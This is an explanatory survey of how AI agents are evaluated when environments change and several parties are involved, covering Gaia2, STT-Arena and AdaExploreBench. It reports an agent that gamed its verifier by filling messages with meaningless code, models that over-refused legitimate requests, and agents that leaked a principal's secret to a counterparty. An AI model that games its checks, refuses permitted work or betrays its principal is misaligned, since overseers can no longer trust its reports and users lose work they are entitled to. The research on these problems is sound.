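# Evaluating AI agents when conditions change and several parties are involved

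## What changes, who is involved, and why ordinary benchmarks miss it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in several steps to reach a goal. Today it is usually a language model connected to software tools. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks. Each task has an environment to act in (a website, a calendar, a database, sometimes a second language model playing a customer) and a verifier, the program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Most benchmarks assume that the environment is stable and well enough specified, and that the objective is explicit and reduces to a clean success signal (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*). In practice, the second assumption usually means that the agent has to satisfy only one person.

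In a typical benchmark, an agent might have to book a dinner for six on Friday. One user states the requirements (seven o'clock, under $40 a head, one vegetarian), the agent searches a list of restaurants, and a booking tool confirms the table. The listings change during the run only when the agent makes a booking. The verifier then checks the database for a booking that meets the requirements.

Now suppose the restaurant's kitchen floods after the agent has read the listing and before it books. Two guests also write to the agent directly, one asking for somewhere cheaper and the other asking to start at eight, but the organiser has already promised a third guest that dinner will end by nine. The agent has to notice that the listing is out of date and work out whose wishes count. Neither ability affects its score on the first version of the task.

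Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, credit fixed tasks with making models easy to compare and results easy to repeat. But fixed tasks also limit what a benchmark covers. The team mapped a representative set of interactive benchmarks and found that most scored whether the agent reached its goal, while few scored recovery from errors or robustness to changing conditions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) classes three of the best-known agent tests as static: WebArena (web navigation), SWE-bench (software repair) and OSWorld (operating a computer). Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, object that in most agent benchmarks, the party the agent talks to is also the party it serves. Anyone introducing a new benchmark has a motive to find gaps in the old ones, and it takes a comparison run to show whether filling a gap would change the scores.

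### A model of the environment

The standard description of a test environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, write it out for an agent that uses tools and talks to a user. Applied to the dinner, the parts are:

- States, s: everything that is true at a given moment, such as which tables are free and what the user has said so far.
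- Actions, a: tool calls (search, book, cancel) and messages to the user.
- Observations, o: tool results, error messages and the user's replies. The agent sees these and not the state itself.
- A transition rule, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that the environment passes to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- A reward, R: the score for the run, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

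The agent chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Because it sees only part of the state, its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The standard model assumes that P and R stay the same over time, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the limits of MDPs. Adding a time index, as in Pₜ(s′ | s, a) and Rₜ(s, a), lets them change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of research on agents that keep learning, puts the index on every component, including the available actions and the function that turns states into observations. The flood changes P, because the same booking request succeeds at 5:00 and fails at 5:05. R changes if the organiser decides halfway through that price matters more than location, and the set of actions changes if the booking site replaces its booking tool.

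We can remove the time index by including time in the state, so that ŝ = (s, t). The rule Pₜ(s′ | s, a) then becomes P(ŝ′ | ŝ, a), which is the same at all times. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* uses this to recast any MDP with changing transitions or rewards as a POMDP with fixed ones, in which time is a part of the state that the agent cannot see.

An environment is non-stationary if its responses or rewards change over time in ways that the agent's current information does not fully predict. Whether a change counts therefore depends on what the agent knows. If the restaurant closes at ten every night and the agent can read both the clock and the opening hours, closing time is an ordinary part of the state, like the size of a table. But after the flood, the agent takes the same action in what looks like the same situation and gets a different result.

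The equivalence is less useful in practice than in theory. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) reject treating a system's whole history as one giant POMDP, because the usual methods need an agent that can return to every state. Nobody can return to past years of a health service, for example. If change is completely arbitrary, the agent has no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers therefore assume that change has some structure, for instance that it is slow, or that it comes in jumps with stable periods between them.

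The timing of a change also determines what a test measures. In Δτ-Bench, the tool set goes through six versions but never changes during a run. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that when changes happen only between runs, and each run starts with a clean description of the task, the test mostly measures how well the agent handles a new task. Recovery is harder when the agent's working context contains both old and new evidence and the agent has to tell which still holds. Dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment, suits that case. Δτ-Bench falls between these two cases because some of the agents it covers carry stored procedures from one tool version to the next.

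### Four sources of change

Chandak and colleagues call a change passive if outside factors cause it, active if the agent's own past actions cause it, and hybrid if both do. When designing tests, it helps to distinguish more finely between outside events, altered tools or rules, changes the agent causes, and other parties adapting to the agent.

Outside events, such as the flooded kitchen, happen regardless of what the agent does. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built several into a grid game in which the agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. Hazards spread from cell to cell, and conditions shift every 25 steps, which can change how reliably the agent's moves work.

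Altered tools or rules change what the agent can or should do, even if nothing else in its environment changes. Qiao and colleagues produced their versions by renaming, splitting and merging tools, checking each time that the underlying capabilities remained available. An update can break a familiar procedure, which the agent will notice. It can also open a shorter route while the old one keeps working, in which case no error message prompts the agent to look for the new route.

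The agent can also cause the change. Chandak and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the later returns from both. If each day of running cuts all later returns by 5%, a robot that always runs gets 10 on the first day but only about 7.7 on the sixth. Over twenty days it collects about 128, against 160 for a robot that always walks. Yet on any single day, running gives a higher reward than walking, so a method that models the decline as having outside causes will choose to run every day and make the damage worse. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generalises this by letting the transition rule and the reward depend on the policy in use. For example, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

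Pedestrians and drivers have aims of their own, which makes them adapting parties and not worn motors. The mathematics shows where the change comes from. Let b be another party's action and π(b | s) its habits. As long as those habits stay fixed, the agent can average over them:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

While π stays fixed, the environment is an ordinary stationary one. When π changes, P changes too, even though the rules of the underlying world stay the same. For example, if booking agents routinely reserve five tables and cancel four, restaurants may start to demand deposits. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) combines this kind of change with an outside event. Language models compete in auctions against opponents that adapt, and market preferences shift partway through the experiment.

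A designer can script floods and tool updates so that every agent faces the same change at the same point. But wear and adaptation depend on what the agent did earlier, so two agents soon face different environments, and comparing them fairly takes more runs and more care.

### Four stakeholder roles

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not they can instruct the agent. The four recurring roles are the principal, the counterparty, the rule-setter and the affected outsider.

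The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the organiser of the dinner. The counterparty is someone the agent deals with but does not represent, here the restaurant. Li and Shi show why a test should distinguish between them. In one of their cases, an agent sells a used car for an owner who asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and wants that minimum kept secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price. An agent that tries to help whoever it is talking to will reveal the $12,000 minimum.

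The study tested 13 models on 36 such cases, each under three sets of instructions. Nine models did harm in at most 19.5% of runs, and three did harm in 53.6% or more. Those three rarely leaked anything and failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, such as an owner's request for a summary of her own notes. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked them as the safest. Language models judged the runs. Three judges agreed on all 60 runs in a sample, but the sample contained only clear-cut cases, so their agreement is weak evidence of how reliable the judging is on borderline ones.

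The rule-setter fixes the limits within which the agent works for its principal. For example, the company behind a booking app might forbid deposits above $50, whatever the user says. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, which can conflict. Some documents use "principal" more broadly. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models counts Anthropic and the businesses that build on its models as principals, alongside users. Keeping the rule-setter separate from the principal makes it easier to see when a system advances its developer's interests at the user's expense, a conflict that *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses.

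Affected outsiders are people who take no part in the exchange, such as the couple who lose the last table or customers who have no agent. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) cites a simulation in which, as booking bots spread, airlines could earn add-on fees only from people who still booked for themselves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but rarely found that those people were notified or could challenge what the agent had done. Verifiers can also miss effects on outsiders. A run passes in Δτ-Bench if its database changes include all the required ones, so an agent that booked the right table and a second one by mistake would still pass.

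A guest's role depends on their relationship to the agent. If all six diners can instruct the agent and it must serve each of them, it has six principals. If only the organiser can instruct it, the other five are outsiders who are affected by the result. With several principals, the single reward R splits into R₁, R₂ and so on, one for each person, and an action that raises one may lower another. The designer has to choose whether to add the rewards up or look at the worst-off person. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the habit of assuming one user to training. Chat formats provide a single user role, so messages from several people reach the model as one user's text, and training on human preferences typically reduces those preferences to one reward number.

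### The control condition

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 dinner bookings in which something changes midway. To measure the effect of the changes, we need a control condition with the same tasks, tools and verifier, but without the changes. If the agent also succeeds on 50 bookings in the control condition, the changes made no difference overall and the agent is simply poor at booking dinners. If it succeeds on 90, the changes lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points.

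Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's main results have this gap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro won half of its 50 games on their smallest grid with every disturbance switched on, but the main results include no matching games with the disturbances off. Separate experiments vary one factor with the others disabled, but they use only five games per setting.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *AGIBenchmark* with the control built in. They gave 15 models 24 office, travel and programming tasks, each in two versions. In one, the agent has the final information from the beginning. In the other, it starts with outdated information and receives a correction when it first uses that information, such as a notice that a conference has moved by a day or that a weekend budget has shrunk. Both versions have the same correct outcome and scoring, and they checked that an agent fails if it follows the outdated information.

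Of the 360 pairs of model and task, 52 went from success to failure when the correction was added and 20 went from failure to success, a net loss of about 9 percentage points. Each version ran only once, so some of these 72 switches must be luck. If the correction made no difference, they should split about evenly, and 52 to 20 is well away from even. However, the switches are not independent evidence, because the pairs share the same 24 tasks. The 9-point drop may also understate the difficulty the correction adds, because three models completed none of the tasks in the control version and so could not do worse.

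A second comparison in the same study is directly relevant to bookings. On 12 of the tasks, the first attempt at a key operation returned an unclear status such as "pending". The operation had gone through in half of these runs and failed in the other half. Agents completed 70 of 180 control runs, 67 of 180 when the operation had gone through, and 14 of 180 when it had not. If the study had tested only operations that went through, the unclear status would have looked almost harmless. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear status appeared, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again.

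To test the effect of conflict, the control keeps the same guests but gives them compatible wishes. To test the effect of parties adapting, the control keeps the other side's behaviour unchanged. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used this kind of control with an AI shopper choosing among eight products. After 200 baseline trials, a second model rewrote one seller's product description to appeal to the shopper. The researchers then repeated the trials with nothing else changed except the products' shuffled positions on the page. This isolates the effect of one seller adapting once, although in a real market the other seven would respond.

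## Gaia2: a world that moves while the agent is thinking

In most agent benchmarks, the environment stops while the model generates its next action. A model that takes two minutes to choose a restaurant finds the same tables free as one that takes two seconds. Gaia2, which Meta released in September 2025, sets its tasks on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the agent reasons, so a friend can reply or a deadline can pass before the agent has decided what to do. The probability of reaching the next state s′ is then P(s′ | s, a, d), where s is the current state, a is the action, and d is the time the agent spends producing that action, which most benchmarks treat as zero.

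### The simulated phone

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta introduced alongside the benchmark in *ARE* (2025). It uses a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs. Each app stores data, and the apps have 101 tools in total for reading that data (search emails) or writing to it (send an email). Meta made ten versions of the phone, called universes, each containing the invented correspondence and appointments of a different user.

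An event is anything that happens on the phone, including the agent's tool calls and changes that the scenario's designer has scheduled, such as an incoming email. The designer arranges events in a dependency graph, where an event can happen only after all the events it depends on. The designer can also set a delay. For example, a friend's reply might arrive one minute after the agent tells the user that the invitation has gone out.

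The notification setting determines which events the agent learns about without checking for them. At the lowest setting, it receives only the user's messages. The medium setting, which Gaia2 uses, adds incoming emails, chat messages, cancelled rides and similar events, and the highest setting covers everything. The platform inserts waiting notifications into the model's context just before each step. In one example, a user wants the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks for it in the chat app and looks for the answer there, but the mother replies by email. The notification lets the agent stop searching the chat and open the email.

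The clock advances by however long the model takes to respond. If the provider's server fails, the platform substitutes a simulated response time so the outage does not count against the model. An agent with nothing to do can call a "wait" tool, which makes the simulation jump from one scheduled event to the next, so hours of simulated time pass in minutes. The clock stops between turns, from the agent's report to the user until the next instruction or event.

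### Three minutes to order a cab

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a task with a deadline. The user wants the agent to message each colleague they are meeting today and ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody has answered after three minutes, the agent should order one itself. It has to read the calendar, find the colleagues, send the messages, wait, and then either order the cab or leave it to whoever replied. The agent is on time if it orders the cab no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, here between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds.

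Suppose the last message goes out at 0:00, nobody replies, and the agent needs 5 seconds to produce each action. It calls the wait tool at 0:05, resumes at 3:00 and orders the cab at 3:05. If each action takes 30 seconds instead, the wait starts at 0:30. An agent that then waits a full three minutes resumes at 3:30, when it has already missed the deadline. If it shortens the wait to resume at 3:00, the order still goes out at 3:30. It can succeed only by resuming and starting on the order before 2:55. But if a colleague then replies at 2:58, the agent has already checked its notifications and doesn't see the reply, so the user gets an unwanted cab.

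Both agents understand the task equally well. Instructions to act "immediately" leave a similar margin. The annotators enter them as a two-second delay, so the agent has 27 seconds to act after the triggering event.

### The seven splits

Human annotators wrote 800 core scenarios, 160 for each of five splits. The remaining 320 scenarios reuse a sample of 160 core scenarios twice, once with added noise and once with the apps replaced by other agents. The scores below are September 2025 success rates for two of the strongest models that Froger and colleagues tested.

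| Split | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order, such as updating the ages of all contacts under 25 | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps into one answer | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Ambiguity | Do the clear parts of a task and report what is contradictory or impossible | 51.9% | 27.3% |
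| Adaptability | Revise a plan after a reply or cancellation | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Time | Act at the right moment, within scenarios of at most five minutes | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools, altered tool definitions and irrelevant messages | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Agent2Agent | Work through agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% |

The overall score averages the seven individual scores. It is a weak guide to how well an agent copes with change, because only Adaptability, Time and Noise centre on changes in the environment.

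The Noise split comes closest to having a proper control, because the same 160 scenarios also exist without noise. Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended thinking, completed 31.2% of them with no noise, 35.0% at the low setting, 23.8% at the default setting and 8.1% at the highest. The drop from no noise to the default setting is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop to the highest setting is not.

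The Adaptability split has no such counterpart, and its scores are harder to interpret. The platform checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and triggers the next turn only if that work was correct. An agent that sends the first invitation to the wrong person never sees the reply it was meant to adapt to, and the run counts as a failure of adaptability. The annotation rules also make the changes much less surprising, because each task has to state what the agent may do if something changes. For example, a user arranging to view a flat tells the agent to reschedule if a friend proposes another time.

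### Checking what the agent changed

For each scenario, the annotators recorded the shortest list of write actions that completes the task. The verifier compares the agent's write actions with this list and ignores its read actions, so an agent can search as much as it likes. It first counts the calls to each writing tool, and the counts have to agree. The one exception, according to Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, is that the agent may send the user one additional message. The verifier then makes four checks:

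- Consistency: the agent used the right tool with the right inputs. Identifiers, such as which email it replied to, have to match exactly, while a language model compares free text.
- Causality: the agent did each action after those it depends on. Unrelated actions can come in any order.
- Timing: actions with a set delay fell within the permitted window.
- Completeness: every action on the list has a match.

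Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, and it agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs. A language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt agreed on 72%. Most of its mistakes were passing runs that had failed. Only 53% of the runs it passed were labelled successes, compared with 99% for the verifier. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from splitting the judgement into small checks and using ordinary code for most of them.

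The remaining language-model checks can still be manipulated. When Meta used an early version of the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its messages with long strings of meaningless conditional code, which the judging model accepted as correct answers. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

Counting write actions also makes Gaia2 stricter than Δτ-Bench, since an accidental second booking is enough to fail a run. Gaia2 tests whether an agent recovers from changes in its environment, but it penalises the agent for correcting its own mistakes. If an agent enters an appointment at the wrong time and then corrects it, the run fails because the correction adds a call. An agent also fails if it sends a message through the wrong one of the phone's two messaging apps.

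### Speed and reasoning in the 2025 results

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but it failed every Time scenario in all three runs, 480 attempts in total. With less reasoning, it did better on Time and worse on most other splits. At low effort it scored 2.3% on Time and 52.7% on Execution, and at minimal effort it scored 5.2% on Time and 31.9% on Execution. No model scored above 8.5% on Time.

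Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time split in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. The scenarios and the verifier stayed the same, so the comparison is a good control for speed. GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but it was too slow to pass any of them when generation time counted. Using the instant score for Time would raise GPT-5's overall score from 42.1% to 47.0%.

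Speed in this sense depends on the whole system, not only the model. The same model would respond sooner on faster hardware or a less busy server. The test software also slowed reasoning models down by discarding their reasoning after every step, since a model takes longer when it has to work out its plan again before each action. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the reasoning may not suit GPT-5 or Claude.

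GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios in instant mode, and the results don't show why. It may have planned badly or lost track of time. The standard set-up may also have contributed, because it allows only one tool call per step and some scenarios need several actions within a narrow window. An agent that has to message three colleagues, for example, must send the messages one at a time and reason before each.

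To test this, Froger and colleagues let some models make several calls at once. GPT-5 at low effort finished Time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Parallel calls were not enough to fix the problem, but the comparison did not include GPT-5 at high effort, which had the most to gain from saving time.

The instant mode also does not test whether an agent can decide how much to think, because it does not count the time spent thinking. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should reason briefly about routine steps and at length only about difficult ones. GPT-5's three settings do not show whether this would work, since each fixes the level of effort for the whole run.

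### Scores from 2026

In June 2026, GPT-5 (high) was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, whose newest entry dated from 30 September 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has more recent scores, published in October 2026, for 128 scenarios from the Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time splits. Each model ran in a plain loop (reason, call a tool, read the result, repeat) and also in several systems that divide the work among sub-agents. In the paper's own system, POrchestra, a sub-agent can pause and request different instructions or tools from a coordinating model. The first row of the table gives GPT-5's 2025 results on the full versions of the same four splits.

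| Agent | Adaptability | Time | Average of four splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), plain loop, 2025 | 40.4% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain loop | 28.1% | 25.0% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain loop | 37.5% | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, POrchestra | 31.3% | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, POrchestra | 46.9% | 28.1% | 55.5% |

The best current score is 55.5%, but it comes from an easier mix of splits than the original 42.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are fast, inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Each split has 32 scenarios, so one scenario changes a split's score by about 3 points.

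The Time scores look like a large improvement on 2025, when the best score was 8.5%. The size of the improvement depends on whether the clock ran while the models were generating text. If it did, fast models have overcome much of the problem that made GPT-5 fail. Otherwise, the right comparison is with GPT-5's 34.4% in instant mode, and there has been little progress.

The results for Adaptability are easier to interpret because they compare systems under the same conditions. AutoAgents, which sets up its team of sub-agents before work begins, completed none of the Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models Feng and colleagues tried. It also did worse than the plain loop on Execution, but it still completed between 15.6% and 25.0% of those scenarios. When they stopped POrchestra from revising a sub-agent's task during the run, its overall success rate fell by 10.2 points. Both findings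 suggest that a fixed division of labour hurts performance when circumstances change.

Future scores will need more careful interpretation, because developers now train on Gaia2. Xu and colleagues used 458 of the 800 public scenarios to train a small model and kept 189 for testing. They assigned each universe entirely to training or testing, so the model never trained on the contacts and emails in the test scenarios. They also replaced the judging model with a smaller one, took one vote from it instead of three, and clarified the instructions about waiting for notifications. Any of these changes could affect a score even if the agent hadn't improved.

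### STT-Arena: sudden changes without a running clock

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) argues that Gaia2 mostly tests gradual or predictable change. Its own benchmark has 227 tasks in which a trigger, activated by time, place or the state of the task, suddenly makes the agent's plan unworkable. The disruptions fall into nine types, including expired booking windows, blocked routes and failures that spread from one site to others. In 30 of the tasks, no solution remains after the change, and the agent succeeds by recognising this and telling the user.

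In one STT-Arena example, an agent has to send insulin from a distribution hub to a clinic. It checks the clinic's opening hours, assigns a refrigerated vehicle and dispatches it. An emergency order then shortens the clinic's hours, moving the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. To succeed, the agent has to check the hours again, cancel the first delivery and send a different vehicle by a direct route. The model's thinking time doesn't affect the scenario, so STT-Arena tests replanning separately from speed.

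The best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 34.5%. Opus completed 41.8% of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action, and 23.7% of the hard ones, where one problem leads to others. None of the models given eight attempts per task reached 50%. Agents that failed often kept repeating a call that the change had made useless, or mistook a new restriction for a technical error. Others found a new plan but did not check that it met the whole original request. For example, they moved supplies to a site but left it short.

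Hui and colleagues also built a version without the triggers. All four models they compared did better on it, and their ranking changed, which suggests that ordinary tests would not have identified the model that handles disruption best. But removing the triggers meant rewriting the checklists used for scoring, so part of the gap could come from the new checklists.

One model, Qwen-3.5-397B, generated the tasks, simulated the user and judged the impossible cases. Three people checked the final set, but generated tasks can contain mistakes that are hard to spot. In the insulin example, the clinic closes at noon in the task plan but at ten in the notes for the simulated user.

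Training on similar tasks raised the score of a model with only 4 billion parameters from 10.6% to 27.2%. The model improved more at recognising when to give up than at replanning. Its success rate on the impossible tasks rose from 10.0% to 64.4%, higher than that of Opus, and this accounted for more than two-fifths of the overall gain.

### Scripted people and cooperative agents

Gaia2 scripts every change before the run begins. The friend who might prefer a different flat sends the same reply however the agent words its invitation, even if the agent cancelled on her the week before. Scripting makes runs comparable, since every agent that reaches an event faces the same one. It also means that the people in a scenario, like the flooded kitchen, change the agent's situation but do not respond to how the agent treats them.

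The Agent2Agent split adds other agents, but they have no separate interests of their own. The main agent loses direct access to the apps and has to send requests to "app agents", which carry them out and report back. In the main results, every agent in a run uses the same model. When Froger and colleagues also tested mixed teams, those using only Llama 4 Maverick completed 8.5% of scenarios, those using only Claude 4 Sonnet completed 29.3%, and the two mixed teams completed 16.2% and 18.3%. The main agent's model and the app agents' model therefore both affect the result.

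These figures measure how well agents delegate. An app agent for cabs has no reason to overcharge, conceal a cheaper ride or put another customer first, because it works towards the same goal as the agent that called it. Every scenario has one principal, whereas in MAMUBench each person has their own agent and all of them draw on a shared resource.

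## AdaExploreBench: rules that change without notice

Gaia2 notifies its agent when a friend replies or a ride falls through. Other changes come without notice, as when a planning rule that worked last week starts to give bad results. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out a hidden rule by experiment and then realise, from its own results, that the rule has changed. It has 256 test episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

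### One episode on a factory floor

In one episode, the agent plans production at a factory. Each case describes a work order using eight numbers, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in the production line's output. The agent chooses one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, move the order within its line, authorise overtime, or reroute the order to other capacity. Only three of the eight numbers affect which action is best. The agent has to find out which three, how they combine, and whether a higher value of each calls for a stronger or weaker action.

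The episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can run up to 16 probes. In a probe, it makes up a case and sees what each of the four actions would earn. Probes take extra computation but don't reduce the agent's score. After answering a batch, the agent sees what each of its chosen actions earned. The benchmark then masks the batch by deleting the cases and the chosen actions from the agent's context, but keeps the payoffs and the probe results. Without masking, an agent could learn the rule from old cases and never run a probe. It can learn little from the payoffs alone except whether its current idea of the rule still works.

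In this episode, the rule changes after the seventh batch:

| Factor | Effect in batches 1–7 | Effect in batches 8–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours remaining | More hours favour a stronger action | The same |
| Output trend | A rising trend favours a weaker action | A rising trend favours a stronger action |
| Expected machine recovery time | A longer time favours a stronger action | None |
| Forecast machine downtime | None | More downtime favours a stronger action |

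In every test episode, after batch five, six or seven, one factor replaces another and a second factor reverses direction. The instructions warn that the rule may change between batches and that a marked drop in payoffs can be a sign of this, but they don't say whether or when it will change.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had identified all three factors and their directions before the change. Just after the change, the agent ran two probes that differed only in the output trend. Raising the trend from −1 to 1 increased the payoff for overtime from −0.08 to 0.12 and lowered the payoff for moving the order within its line from 0.67 to 0.51. A rising trend now favoured a stronger action, but the agent kept its old view. In one of the next cases, output was falling steeply. The old rule would have favoured a strong action here, and the agent rerouted the order. Rerouting earned −0.33, while moving the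 order within its line would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, the agent named the new factor correctly but still had the effect of the trend backwards.

### Four rule families

Each rule belongs to one of four families, which the instructions describe. The benchmark first rescales every factor to run from −1 to 1. For example, the steep fall in output above, −10.63 on a scale from −16 to 16, becomes −0.66. An additive rule, like the one in the factory episode, multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results, so a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another.

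The other three families use thresholds. A factor's margin is how far it lies past its threshold in the direction that favours a stronger action. Suppose three factors have margins of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1:

- A conjunctive rule requires every condition to hold, so it uses the lowest margin, −0.2.
- A disjunctive rule requires only one condition to hold, so it uses the highest margin, 0.6.
- A lexicographic rule checks the factors in a fixed order and uses the first one that is decisive. If the third factor comes first and margins within 0.15 of zero are indecisive, the rule skips 0.1 and uses the next factor in the order.

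The benchmark converts the result to a score between −1 and 1, and cut-offs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 separate the four actions. It sets the conversion so that, before the change, each action is best in about a quarter of cases.

Some probes are useless under some families. With the conjunctive rule above, raising the first margin from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing, because the second factor still determines the result. An agent that ran only this probe might conclude that the first factor was irrelevant.

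### Calibrated accuracy and the main results

Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. For each case, it places the chosen action's payoff on a scale from 0 (the worst action) to 1 (the best). If p is the agent's average on this scale and b is the average that random choice would get, then:

Calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

In the case that GPT-6 Sol got wrong, the payoffs of the four actions, from mildest to strongest, were 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. On the 0-to-1 scale they become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, so choosing at random would average 0.40. If this were the only case, the calibrated accuracies would be 28%, 100%, −62% and −66%, which average to zero. Scoring 100% requires choosing the best action every time, even just after the rules change, so even an ideal learner would probably fall short. Wang and colleagues report no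 human score.

The table shows the main results and how each model's score changed in three comparison settings. Gemini-3.8-Flash did not take part in the comparisons.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Distinct probes per episode | Change with no drift | Change with past cases visible | Change with forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
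| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | +12.8 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | +6.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |

### Too little evidence, or a missed change?

The first comparison removes the drift, so the original rule holds to the end. The second keeps the drift but turns off masking, so the agent can look back at the cases it has answered. The paper's main text reports average gains of 6.2 points without drift and 9.4 points with past cases visible, excluding Qwen3.5-9B. Over all seven models, the appendix reports gains of 5.3 and 10.3 points. In both sets of averages, hiding past cases lowers scores more than changing the rule does.

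The averages combine very different results. Small models gain almost nothing without drift, because they learn too little of the first rule to lose much when it changes. Qwen3.8-27B gains 12.8 points without drift but does worse when it can see past cases. Seeing them, it makes 17 probes per episode instead of 42 and almost never repeats an old probe after the change, so it is probably relying on cases that no longer apply.

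GPT-6 Sol's result is harder to explain. In the first batch after the change, scores fell by an average of 27 points among the models that had learned the rule, including GPT-6 Sol. Yet removing the change raised GPT-6 Sol's overall score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was already near the best it could do in a stable environment. But it also ran 99 distinct probes per episode with the change and only 57 without it. In stable episodes, it may have stopped investigating once its rule worked fairly well, while the drop in payoffs after a change may have pushed it to learn more.

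Making past cases visible also doesn't isolate the problem of gathering evidence, because the cases visible after the change include some from the new rule, which could help the agent notice the change. To show what they had noticed, agents had to name the relevant factors and their directions before the change and again at the end. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna were no better at identifying what had changed when they could see past cases, even though their scores rose by more than 16 points. They may have chosen actions by matching new cases to similar old ones, which doesn't require an explicit rule.

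In 36% of episodes in the main runs, the models reported exactly the same factors and directions before and after the change. They correctly identified 34% of the factor replacements but only 11% of the reversals. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal as correct only if the agent has the direction right both before and after. But reversals are also hard for the models, as the factory episode shows. GPT-6 Sol had the first direction right and a clear pair of probes showing the second, yet it still missed the reversal.

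### Why more probing did not reliably help

Across the eight models, those that probed more tended to score higher. This may be because stronger models do more of everything, so Wang and colleagues also forced agents to run a minimum number of probes before every batch. On average across the seven models, distinct probes rose from 43 to 63 per episode and calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and scored slightly lower.

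The most likely reason is that many of the extra probes were uninformative. An agent that varies four factors at once can't tell which one changed the payoffs, and if it varies only one factor under a conjunctive rule, it may see no effect. This is an inference, because the study didn't measure how informative the probes were. Long lists of results may also have made the useful ones harder to find.

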